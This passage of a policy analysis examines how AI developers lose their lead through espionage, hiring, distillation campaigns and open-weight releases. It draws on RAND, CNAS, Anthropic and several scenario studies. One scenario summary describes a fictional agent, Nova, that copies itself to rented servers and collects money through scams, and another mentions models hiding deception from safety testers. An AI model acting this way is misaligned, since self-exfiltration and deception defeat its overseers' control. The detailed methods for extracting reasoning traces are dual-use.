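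RAND's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to the same five classes of attacker as its security levels for model weights. Each level builds on the one below.

| Level | Examples of what it adds | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection; private test copies of AI systems | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Encrypted devices; exit procedures for leavers; sensitive work shared only with teams that need it | Minimal |
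| ISL3 | Formal secrecy labels; separate compartments; no personal devices for AI research; monitoring of staff behaviour | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Networks cut off from the internet; rooms shielded against radio and sound; travel rules; false information planted to trace leaks | Changes how the organisation works |
| ISL5 | Government-style clearances; no remote work; housing on site; nobody working in two of the top compartments | Severe |

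The main defense is to divide secrets into compartments, which limits how much each spy can leak. Suppose 200 people know every secret and each independently has a 1% chance of being a spy. There is an 87% chance that everything leaks. If the company splits the same people and secrets into ten equal compartments, each compartment has an 18% chance of containing a spy, so the company loses 18% of its secrets on average. The chance that at least one compartment leaks is still 87%, but a spy in one compartment can't leak the others. However, AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, and anyone who works in two compartments could leak both.

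The experts disagreed about the upper levels. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential for defending against a state. Those who wanted strong security mostly accepted that it would be expensive, but argued about whether the secrets were worth the expense, a question RAND leaves to the companies.

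Aschenbrenner has no such doubt. He wants researchers to work in secure government-style rooms, with intensive vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave, and he says that only a government can provide this. His main evidence is an estimate from one unnamed security expert, and it concerns model weights rather than algorithmic secrets. The expert thought that China could probably still steal AGI weights even after an all-out private security effort, and that only something close to a government project would bring the chance below 10%. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, more cautiously, think companies can probably manage the first three levels within a recognisable corporate structure, and that some measures at the top two might need government help and years of preparation.

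He also answers the objection that security slows research. A company that loses 10% of its speed may fall behind its American rivals, but if all of them accept the same loss, the United States keeps a lead built at 90% of full speed instead of losing it all. This argument works if leaks would erase the whole lead. If China would find most of the methods by itself soon after American companies do, the United States gives up 10% of its speed for a much smaller gain.

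One of his own examples suggests that private firms can protect secrets better than he fears. People told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could destroy a quantitative trading firm's advantage, yet such firms keep their secrets. This shows that a secret can be protected even when it takes only an hour to explain, though these firms usually guard against other firms rather than a state intelligence service.

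### Theft and lawful hiring

A follower gains the same knowledge whether a researcher secretly sends it while working for a competitor or joins the follower and uses it there, but the first is espionage and the second can be legal. Theft is much better documented in the publicly known cases than knowledge transfer through legal job moves.

In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. Toner counts this as a theft of algorithmic secrets, and it is the clearest example, though she does not attribute it to any government. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to American AI companies. The loss was mostly data rather than algorithmic secrets, but it shows that information can leak through a developer's suppliers as well as its staff.

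Linwei Ding's case is the best documented. He joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, and from May 2022 to May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to a personal account. There were more than 1,000 files, according to the indictment described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He pasted text into a note-taking app on his work laptop, then converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. During this time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded another. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document from his company that proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

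A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't proved that he intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade secret convictions stand. In September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, and he is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The United States has since sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

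The case is good evidence that an insider can take a great deal from a well-defended company. Aschenbrenner thought Google probably had the best security of any AI laboratory, and Ding took more than 2,000 pages from it, thousands of times the size of Dean's kilobyte. The case is weaker evidence for the scenarios, because the files covered chips, networking and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, not the methods for training a better model. Toner notes that chip designs are of limited use to a thief who can't get into a leading chip factory. Since the August ruling, the case is also no longer a proven example of spying for China.

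American companies accuse one another too. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI over the departure of at least eight employees, claiming that OpenAI had induced them to bring secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI hadn't described any wrongdoing by OpenAI itself or any use of stolen secrets there, but she let xAI try again (Dagens, *Court throws out Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI*). In June she found that xAI still hadn't shown that OpenAI had induced one of its engineers to take secrets (The Straits Times 2026, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*). She dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI cannot bring the same claim again (Chen 2026, *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*).

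On this reasoning, hiring a group of employees from a rival isn't evidence of theft. A follower with enough money can therefore recruit openly, and most security measures won't stop it. Exit interviews and confidentiality agreements may keep a departing employee from taking files, but they can't stop her from remembering which experiments failed. Compartmentalizing research limits how much each employee learns.

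Recruitment across the Pacific is harder to measure. The evidence from ByteDance's e-mails is second-hand, and Ding's application to a Shanghai programme for overseas talent is a single case. Neither shows how many researchers move in each direction between American and Chinese developers each year, or how much unpublished knowledge they carry. Those numbers would matter more to a forecast than any verdict. Court cases also over-represent careless people, because someone who remembers one sentence leaves no trail, unlike someone who copies 2,000 pages.

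### How long a secret keeps its value

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a secret can expire when a better method replaces it or when somebody else discovers it. They think some secrets stay valuable for only weeks and others for years. Products can also reveal some secrets. Once a company sells a model that visibly reasons before it answers, rivals know the approach works, even if they don't know the details. They may see no sign of a subtle improvement to training.

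A follower that steals a training method gains roughly the time its own researchers would have needed to find it, minus the time needed to put it to use. Suppose a spy delivers a method in January that the follower's researchers would have found in July. If preparing a new training run takes three months, the theft saves three months. It would save no time if the researchers would have found the method in March.

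R1 is hard to interpret because the public evidence doesn't show whether DeepSeek found the method by itself or a leak helped. If DeepSeek found it by itself within months, methods of this kind don't stay secret for long, and strict security would have helped the Americans very little. If a leak helped, the same few months show how badly the Americans needed that security.

Automated research would produce new secrets faster and make old ones obsolete sooner. A researcher who leaves a company with a progress multiplier of 10 and joins a rival three months later has missed the equivalent of 30 months of unassisted work. Hiring then becomes a poor way to keep up, while a spy still inside the company becomes more valuable because he can report every month. In *AI 2027*, this is when OpenBrain removes China's last spy. By then, the AI systems themselves hold much of the knowledge. RAND's team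 warns that an internal coding assistant with broad access might show a researcher secrets from someone else's compartment, so a company could reduce its human insiders to 100 and still have its secrets exposed by the assistant.

### Who can use a stolen secret

RAND's team considers some methods more valuable than any single model because they can improve every later generation of models. That only helps someone who is building those models. A thief without a model-building project, like Russia in *AI 2027*, might have to sell what it steals.

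Even a follower with its own AI project gains less from stealing secrets than Aschenbrenner's factor of 10 to 100 may suggest. If it has a tenth of the leader's compute and its methods are a tenth as efficient, it has a hundredth of the leader's effective compute. Stealing every method would raise that to a tenth, and a country with a thousandth of the leader's compute would reach only a thousandth. Aschenbrenner worries about China in particular because he thinks it may be able to build more power and datacentres than the United States, in which case secrets could be the main thing it lacks. Anthropic considers compute to be China's main shortage, so it has less reason to see secrets as decisive.

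Some secrets do help newcomers. RAND's team singles out techniques for improving a model after its main training or while it runs, which can be cheap and simple enough for a small group to apply to someone else's published model. A state like *AI 2027*'s Russia could use these techniques without training its own frontier model, but it would have an improved version of the published model, not the leader's model.

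## Distillation from a rival's outputs

Anthropic's *2028* argues that Chinese developers stay close to American ones by making up for their shortage of chips, both by obtaining American chips despite export controls and by training their models on the outputs of American models. This explanation does not rely on espionage.

In the future Anthropic wants, the American government has stopped both, and the American lead of 12 to 24 months is still growing. When an American company releases a model that is a big step forward, as Anthropic considers its Mythos Preview of April 2026 to be, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the other future, China is only a few months behind. Chinese companies and state agencies put their models to use faster, which may matter more than the remaining gap, and the models' low price wins customers abroad.

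Anthropic argues that more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and that better models then help to build their successors. A country with far fewer chips should therefore fall further and further behind. Chinese developers have not done so, which Anthropic attributes to the two workarounds as well as to their talent. But it says only that the 12 to 24 months "may be possible" and gives no calculation. The two workarounds also overlap. Anthropic expects tighter chip controls to hamper distillation, so chip controls alone might bring about much of its good future.

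The paper uses a scenario to advocate for policies in which Anthropic has a commercial interest. Cheap Chinese models compete with Claude, so a crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic's revenue as well as the American lead. Anthropic also uses the paper to ask the government to promote American AI abroad, and it was still campaigning for tighter export controls two months later (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). None of this makes its claims false. Anthropic is the best-placed source because it can see how people use Claude, but outsiders can't, so its claims are hard to check.

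### From prompts to a trained model

A follower that wants its model to repair software, for example, first needs access to a stronger model that does this well. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so a Chinese laboratory has to go through resellers with accounts elsewhere. It then sends prompts in bulk. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an approximate example, a prompt instructing Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Any customer might send such a prompt once, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are harder to explain as ordinary use.

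The follower saves the answers. The most valuable ones include a reasoning trace, the steps that lead to the answer, because the student model can then learn how to solve a problem as well as what a solution looks like. Many American developers hide these traces. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek obtained substitutes by showing Claude completed answers and asking it to write out the reasoning that might have produced them. These traces may not match what Claude actually did, but a student can still learn from them.

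Next, the follower removes bad answers. It can run code against tests and compare mathematical results with known solutions. If no such check exists, it can ask the stronger model to find errors. It then fine-tunes its own model on the remaining answers, which makes the model more likely to produce similar ones.

The stronger model can also help by grading the student's own attempts at a problem during reinforcement learning, without supplying answers to copy. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude this way, with scoring rubrics. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from an American security think tank, explains why the quality of the grader matters. Any model can check a simple sum, but only a very capable one can judge whether a whole codebase has been converted to another programming language without breaking anything. Judging a solution is often easier than producing one, so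 a student trained this way might learn things its grader couldn't have shown it.

Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories use American models as research tools. Having Claude write training code isn't distillation, since none of Claude's text has to enter the training data. But it depends on the same access, so a policy that cut off that access would stop it too.

### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

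Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced distillation under that name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). In their work on image and speech recognition, a student model learned from more than the teacher model's final answers. The same method works for language models, which assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one) before writing it. If the teacher gives "doctor" 60%, "nurse" 30% and "surgeon" 10%, and then writes "doctor", a student trained on all three probabilities learns that "nurse" was also a reasonable choice, which it could not learn from the written word alone.

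If the teacher gives token *i* probability *p*ᵢ and the student gives it *q*ᵢ, training on the full probabilities minimises −Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ, while training on text minimises −log *q*ᵧ, where *y* is the token the teacher wrote. If the teacher samples tokens from its own probabilities, the text-only loss is on average exactly the full-probability loss, but it is much noisier. The student would need about 100 continuations of the same sentence to estimate a token's 60% probability with a standard error of five percentage points, whereas the full probabilities give it immediately.

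Hinton's team also divided the scores behind the probabilities by a "temperature" above 1. This flattens the probabilities, so the student learns more from how the teacher ranks the unlikely answers.

A developer that distils its own model has all these numbers, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model, but customers of a closed model mostly get text. That may be partly why the campaigns against American companies are so large.

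### How much the student gains

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo and colleagues tested distillation using DeepSeek's own model, R1, as the teacher. They fine-tuned smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples put together with R1. A version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) then solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same base model solved only 47% when the team trained it by large-scale reinforcement learning without a teacher.

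Training on a teacher's answers therefore helped a great deal with this one skill. But a 1.5-billion-parameter student reached only 28.9% after training on the same examples, so the gain depends heavily on the student. The students also learned from R1's complete reasoning traces. A customer of a closed model would have to trick the model into revealing its traces or reconstruct them. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that advancing beyond the current frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

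For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had hardly improved on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover well. They had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style, and using a better base model helped more than adding copied text. The base models were weak by today's standards, so we may learn little from this result about a follower that is only months behind.

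More recently, Epoch AI measured public distilled models. CNAS reports that distillation meaningfully improved the models' performance on specific benchmarks, but calls the measurements limited.

There is less evidence about defences. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani et al., 2025) tests one that slightly changes the teacher model's word choices, so that its reasoning stays useful to a reader but harms a student model trained on it. In tests on mathematics problems, the students learned much less, but the teacher also became somewhat less accurate. The tests used small models, and a determined follower might rewrite the answers before training on them. So far this is evidence that such a defence can work, but not that it would work against a company like MiniMax.

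### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom CNAS cites, estimates that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The third column of the table divides his estimate among the three developers in proportion to their number of exchanges, which assumes that the average exchange was equally long for each.

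| Developer | Exchanges | Approximate tokens | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 32 to 85 billion | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 122 to 325 billion | Coding by AI agents, tool use |

Anthropic says it is highly confident about who was responsible. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched technical data from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

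CNAS argues that even a third of the tokens would exceed the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1 "by orders of magnitude". Epoch AI puts that data at 6.4 billion tokens, so a third of Lambert's estimate would be about 8 to 21 times as much, closer to one order of magnitude. An equal split is also misleading, because DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, and its share comes to less than the R1 data. The shares for MiniMax and Moonshot are larger. They are still small compared with the trillions of words used in the first stage of training, but very large for the later stages.

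OpenAI and Google published their own accounts on 12 February. According to Just Security, OpenAI said in a letter to the House committee on competition with China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that recent campaigns also use its models to clean data and to support a kind of reinforcement learning. Google's threat report describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract reasoning traces. Google didn't name the companies behind it.

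All three accounts come from the companies whose models the followers were copying, and they cover only the campaigns those companies noticed and chose to disclose. The real total is probably larger, but nobody knows by how much. An exchange with Claude also doesn't prove that the answer was used for training.

### Why the campaigns are hard to stop

To detect distillation, a developer can look for suspicious prompts, false identities, odd network locations and unusual behaviour over time. CNAS describes how middlemen called "transfer stations" hide most of these signs. They resell access to American models, mainly through servers in Hong Kong and Singapore. The leading reseller of Claude on Chinese shopping platforms has completed more than 50,000 transactions. One operator lists banned accounts as a normal business expense. Anthropic found a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent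 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers so that its traffic looked normal.

The middlemen can't hide the prompts, because the model has to process them. But a follower can spread its prompts across several companies, so that each sees only part of the campaign. Amazon, for example, offers Claude through its cloud service and promises customers that it won't share what they type with the model's developer. CNAS wants American companies to share coded fingerprints of suspicious prompts, which would let them recognise a campaign spread across several companies without exchanging the text.

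Anthropic has built software that looks for distillation patterns and coordinated accounts, and it has tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. It hasn't published what share of attempts these measures stop. The 16 million exchanges show that a campaign could get far before Anthropic shut it down.

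Stricter detection also flags honest customers, as Toner warned the Senate. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 95% of distillers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about ten honest customers for every distiller it catches. A company that sells its model to businesses can't simply ban every account it flags.

### Washington's response

On 23 April the White House science office issued a memorandum that blamed "industrial-scale campaigns", mostly from China. The office promised to share information with American companies and hold the foreign developers accountable. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, the bill would direct the government to identify offenders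 in China and Russia and consider sanctions against them, such as adding them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist.

Even if a developer were listed, American companies might still be free to serve it, because CNAS points out that the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat an AI model's answers as a controlled export. CNAS therefore wants the president to use emergency economic powers and Congress to pass a separate bill on remote access to American technology.

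Critics worry instead that the bill covers too much. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), the bill relies heavily on whether someone broke a company's terms of service, which are private contracts that the company can change. The critics would limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence before putting a company on a public list of offenders.

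A dispute in July showed why that evidence matters. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. He described an internal platform that switched quickly between methods of access to avoid detection (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). A day earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had claimed that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones (The Straits Times, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*). Researchers objected that there was no evidence for the claim about K3, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

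Moonshot denied the accusations, according to a CNN report that the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 carried. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, pointed out that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days belonged in the Guinness records (*白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻). China's government had already rejected similar accusations and credited domestic research, investment and international cooperation.

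Xia's argument is good evidence that Fable wasn't the main source of K3's abilities. But Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, since MiniMax had needed only a day to redirect its campaign to a new model. The argument also doesn't cover earlier Claude models, which Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distilling in February. Some outsiders may also have had access to Fable before 1 July, because Anthropic's safety documentation for it dates from 9 June.

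The Model Theft Act had still not become law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. In October, two representatives introduced a milder bill, which would have the government's standards institute work with industry on a definition of distillation attacks and on voluntary defences (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*). Chip controls have moved faster. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

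### Whether distillation is the main factor

Toner, who once sat on OpenAI's board, told the Senate in April that the evidence for Chinese distillation was strong. But she doubted that it explained much of China's progress, and thought several other factors, some of them legitimate, mattered at least as much. She therefore opposed measures aimed at distillation alone, which might hurt American companies or divert resources from defending against hackers and disloyal insiders. She preferred measures that help against several threats, such as sharing information about attackers.

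Her conclusion is a judgement, and she acknowledged that public information doesn't show how much distillation contributes. Her strongest point is that distillation speeds up parts of training but can't copy a whole model. This shows that distillation isn't sufficient for keeping up, but it could still be necessary. A Chinese developer with everything else it needs might still fall a year behind without outputs from American models.

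CNAS makes the best case that distillation matters more than Toner thinks, though it doesn't address her directly. It argues that American models can help at nearly every stage of training a student model, by writing data, revealing their reasoning, cleaning text and grading the student's attempts. The gains can build on one another, because a student that starts from better examples can solve harder problems during reinforcement learning and learn from them too. The follower also uses its own scarce chips less, because American datacentres produce the answers.

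CNAS also cites the companies' behaviour as evidence that distillation works. MiniMax and the others face fierce competition, so putting this much effort into the campaigns would be a remarkable mistake if distillation didn't help them. A researcher at Fudan University has urged Chinese companies to give up their "reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that the practice is widespread.

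This shows that distillation is worth its cost, which may be low. It would make sense for a company to pay for distillation if it saved two months of work on training data, even if the company could have managed without it. Determining whether distillation is decisive would require knowing what Chinese developers would do if they lost access.

CNAS says China has fewer companies than the United States that sell expert-written data and practice environments for reinforcement learning, so Chinese developers might find it hard to replace the outputs of American models quickly if they were cut off. But it also says that once one Chinese developer has absorbed a skill from an American model, others can learn it from that developer's model. Blocking new distillation campaigns would therefore still leave Chinese developers able to share the skills they had already copied.

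CNAS says it is hard to measure how much distillation helps Chinese models. The most direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, but that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outside analysts can't get. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than on abstract puzzles, perhaps because those skills are easier to distil or because Chinese companies work hardest on the skills that make money.

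Mahmood, whose brief for the America First Policy Institute calls for government action against distillation, thinks the steady lag of a few months between American and Chinese models suggests distillation, because distilling a new American model and releasing the result might take about that long. A follower that did its own research and reacted quickly to new ideas could produce a similar lag.

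CNAS gives good reasons to think that distillation saves Chinese developers time, perhaps more than Toner's testimony implies. But neither CNAS nor Anthropic shows that distillation is the main reason those developers keep up.

Distillation by a rival plays almost no role in *AI 2027*, because OpenBrain keeps its best models in-house. Anthropic assumes instead that American companies will still be releasing their big advances in 2028. Its own Mythos Preview is an intermediate case. Anthropic released it only to selected partners, so a follower would have needed access through one of them to distil it.

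## Open release by the developers themselves

A laboratory that distils Claude has to pay resellers, spread its prompts over many accounts and replace the accounts that Anthropic bans. If another developer publishes the weights of an equally good model, the laboratory can download them and distil that model on its own machines, where nobody can monitor it or cut off its access.

### What a release passes on

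Anyone with the weights can run the model, retrain it, shrink it to fit cheaper hardware, or use its outputs to train another model. An open model is more useful for training another model than an equally strong closed one, because the downloader gets the probability of every possible next token and not only the text.

The developer usually doesn't release the training data or the full training recipe. A downloader can therefore change the model but can't easily repeat the training run, and doesn't learn which experiments failed. Running the model also takes chips. If one chip holds 200 gigabytes, a two-terabyte model needs ten of them to run.

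A developer that releases a model can still try to limit what others do with it. In "Decentralised mayhem", the CFG ending in which hackers misuse a published model, OmniAI keeps the software that turns its model into a reliable agent. It also designs the weights so that malicious retraining should fail. Open-source groups quickly write their own agent software, and by December 2027 a research collective has defeated the protection against retraining without making the model worse. Both measures work for a few months at most.

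Open release also spreads capabilities that developers gained through other channels. An open release by OmniAI gives everyone whatever it gained by poaching FrontierAI's researchers. A Chinese developer that distils Claude and publishes the result passes on some of Claude's skill to people who never had a Claude account.

### Open models in CFG's five futures

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) arranges the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios along two axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of developers. Either AI automates its own research and capabilities grow fast, or progress levels off and narrower products take over. Concentration ranges from a single dominant developer to many competing ones. The team started from 25 possible drivers of change, according to the Centre, and stopped updating the content in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released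 R1. Open release varies within the scenarios rather than defining an axis. It depends on developers' investors, governments and rivals, and in several scenarios developers change their minds about it.

In "The Plateau", developers run out of good training text and American investment dries up. Europe builds on open models and adds multi-billion-euro projects, and one European company almost matches the American and Chinese leaders. Some firms publish older models or small versions for phones and laptops, which volunteers adapt to local languages. In the happier ending, "A bright winter", FrontierAI uses five times as much compute as anyone has used on a public model and gets only a modest improvement. Open models keep prices low and put AI within most people's reach. But Europe would probably have caught up eventually without open models, because the leaders had almost stopped improving.

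In the web version of "Big AI", an open developer closes. OmniAI's investors complain that it is giving money away, and its next agent disappoints beside the closed ones. It starts to sell its best models and publishes only smaller, older ones. Then a wave of deepfakes made with open models, some of them targeting the President, turns the White House against open release, and OmniAI's own executives join the rest of the industry in lobbying for restrictions. (Özcan and colleagues tell this scenario without OmniAI.)

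Its two endings differ in whether Europeans have an alternative to American products. In "The agent economy", the EU requires publicly funded models to be open, and a European company, NimbusAI, trains a competitive model on a new European cluster. Users who dislike the American products can often switch to slightly worse open agents. In "Silicon blackmail", Washington also stops cloud providers abroad from hosting large training runs for open models, and Europe has no good replacement when American companies threaten to leave. The happier ending probably depends at least as much on the European cluster as on openness, since NimbusAI couldn't have trained its model without chips.

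In "Arms Race", China discovers a secret American AI project in late 2026, merges its own AI companies into a consortium with the state, and stops publishing weights for military reasons. European developers are about nine months behind and have been building on China's earlier open models, so they get no new ones from China. In 2027 China steals several of FrontierAI's models with an insider's help, and by June it has caught up.

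In "Diplomacy", FrontierAI's agent Nova copies itself to rented servers and collects about $140,000, mostly through scams, before the company shuts it down. The accident eventually leads the United States and China to stop their companies from releasing more capable models, open or closed, while both countries go on developing them in-house. In one ending, this hampers safety research because outside scientists can test their ideas only on older models, which may not be clever enough to hide deception. Blocking releases also gives those shut out more reason to try other ways of getting the technology. In the other ending, a country outside the later licensing treaty tries to steal a licensed company's weights. The attack fails, but investigators find that somebody has blackmailed two researchers into sharing algorithmic insights.

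Open release matters most in "Take-off", the scenario with runaway AI research. The Chinese developer UnboundAI publishes its models but discloses less and less about its data and infrastructure. Europe gives up on having its own AI champion because Chinese open agents are good enough. American officials worry that open models make cyberattacks easier, but also that China will become the world's default supplier. As a compromise, FrontierAI publishes an agent trained largely with public methods, so its weights reveal little of the company's recent research. This is a more reliable way to withhold information than OmniAI's, because downloaders can't extract information from the weights if it wasn't used to create them.

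FrontierAI's agent is already five months out of date when it is released. By 2027, AI has tripled the pace of research inside the company, so if that pace held for all five months, the public is about 15 months of unassisted research behind. Two days later, UnboundAI publishes models that beat the agent at software engineering, too soon for them to have been built on FrontierAI's release. UnboundAI had kept up by using its chips more efficiently and by getting five times as much compute through an alliance.

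In the five scenarios, China does its own research, steals, or falls behind for lack of chips. It never stays close by downloading American models. The groups that depend on open release are small companies, hackers, and, in "Take-off", a terrorist group that plans a biological attack with an open model from UnboundAI. None of them could have trained such a model themselves. Open release seems to matter much less in a race between two well-funded projects.

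### RAND's decentralised futures

A RAND team, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. They chose eight futures for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood, and tested them in 26 interviews. Several actors develop AGI in four of these futures, and open release isn't the cause in three of those four.

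"Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" begins with advances in algorithms and computing power that let companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan each build AGI. In "Cold War 2", the United States and China try to deny each other research and resources but end up with roughly equal systems. In "The Corked Bottle", a serious accident leads to a treaty restricting AGI, which both powers quietly evade.

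Pavel and colleagues include open release in "The Wild Frontier", a scenario in which export controls on chips have failed, governments, companies and political radicals all have AGI, and states lose power. They give three possible reasons why the models spread, without choosing among them: developers publish very powerful models, thieves steal the weights, or AGI turns out to be cheaper and easier to build than expected. Their key assumption, however, is that AGI is cheap and easy to build. If that is true, small groups can build their own, and this future would look much the same even if nobody had ever published a model.

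RAND's team mentions open release in the future where AGI becomes cheap, which is where followers would need it least. Release would matter far more if AGI stayed expensive, because a group without a large datacentre would have few other ways to get a model.

### Why open models drop out of *AI 2027*

In AI 2027, several public models, including one with open weights, match or beat OpenBrain's Agent-0 in early 2026. Agent-0 was OpenBrain's best public model in late 2025. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. After that, open models play no part in how China keeps up.

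In *AI 2027*, China can download a model as good as Agent-0 for free, yet stealing Agent-1 would still speed up its research by nearly 50%. This suggests that the freely available generation helps AI research little compared with the next one. The plot has a gap, though, because an open developer needed only a few months to match Agent-0. If one had matched Agent-1 as quickly, DeepCent could have had the same speed-up by late 2026 without stealing the model. It would still have been behind OpenBrain, which keeps the stronger Agent-2 in-house.

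In the scenario, China also becomes unlikely to release its models openly once it starts to nationalise its AI research and plans to move its best researchers to a guarded site. "Arms Race" describes the same sequence and explicitly states that it ends with China no longer releasing open weights.

A developer that is behind loses little by publishing its models, since the leader already has something better, and free models attract users and outside improvements. OmniAI's managers reason roughly this way before their investors overrule them. A developer close to the frontier would give rivals something they lack. In "Take-off", UnboundAI nevertheless publishes two of its three superintelligent models in early 2029, after weeks of internal debate, because it fears that everyone will otherwise depend on an American one.

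Anthropic claimed in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories were already turning proprietary, which would fit the first pattern. Counting their open releases is a poor way to check that claim, because a laboratory can keep publishing models while it sells its best one, as OmniAI does in "Big AI". UnboundAI keeps its largest model closed even when it publishes the other two. A better check is to compare each laboratory's best open model with its best model overall, though the best model is hard to observe if the laboratory keeps it in-house.

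### Can the leaders close this channel?

Open release is the easiest channel for a single developer to close. The leader can choose not to publish. It doesn't have to give up customers, as it would to stop distillation, or spend years on security.

A follower can use the best model that anyone publishes, even if the leader's stays closed. If a developer is *b* months behind the leader and waits *d* months before it publishes, its release leaves everyone at most *b* + *d* months behind. The smallest *b* + *d* among the developers that still publish therefore limits how far behind anyone has to be. Suppose the two best companies stay closed, and a third is four months behind and publishes after two months. Everyone can then be within six months of the leader, however careful the first two are.

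Open release becomes harder to prevent as more developers approach the frontier. If ten developers are close behind and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its weights private, the chance that all ten do so is only about 35%. In practice, their decisions are not independent. A law can require every company in a country to keep its weights private, while competition can lead a company to publish them, as when the success of FrontierAI's closed model persuades UnboundAI to do so.

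In four of CFG's stories governments step in, with limits based on training compute:

| Story | Who restricts open models | Limit (operations) | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The agent economy" | United States | 10^26 | 2027 |
| "Silicon blackmail" | United States, with a claim to bind cloud providers abroad | 10^26 | 2027 |
| "Decentralised mayhem" | United States, EU and China, through matching laws | 10^26 | 2028 |
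| "Diplomacy" | United States and China, by agreement | 10^27 | 2029 |

All four limits come after a scandal or an accident, when earlier models are already on the internet permanently. One country's ban may also achieve little. In "The agent economy", Europe responds to such a ban by requiring publicly funded models to be open. In "Silicon blackmail", Washington has to threaten tighter export controls on chips to enforce its rule abroad. A limit that covers everyone needs either that kind of power over the chip supply or an agreement with China.

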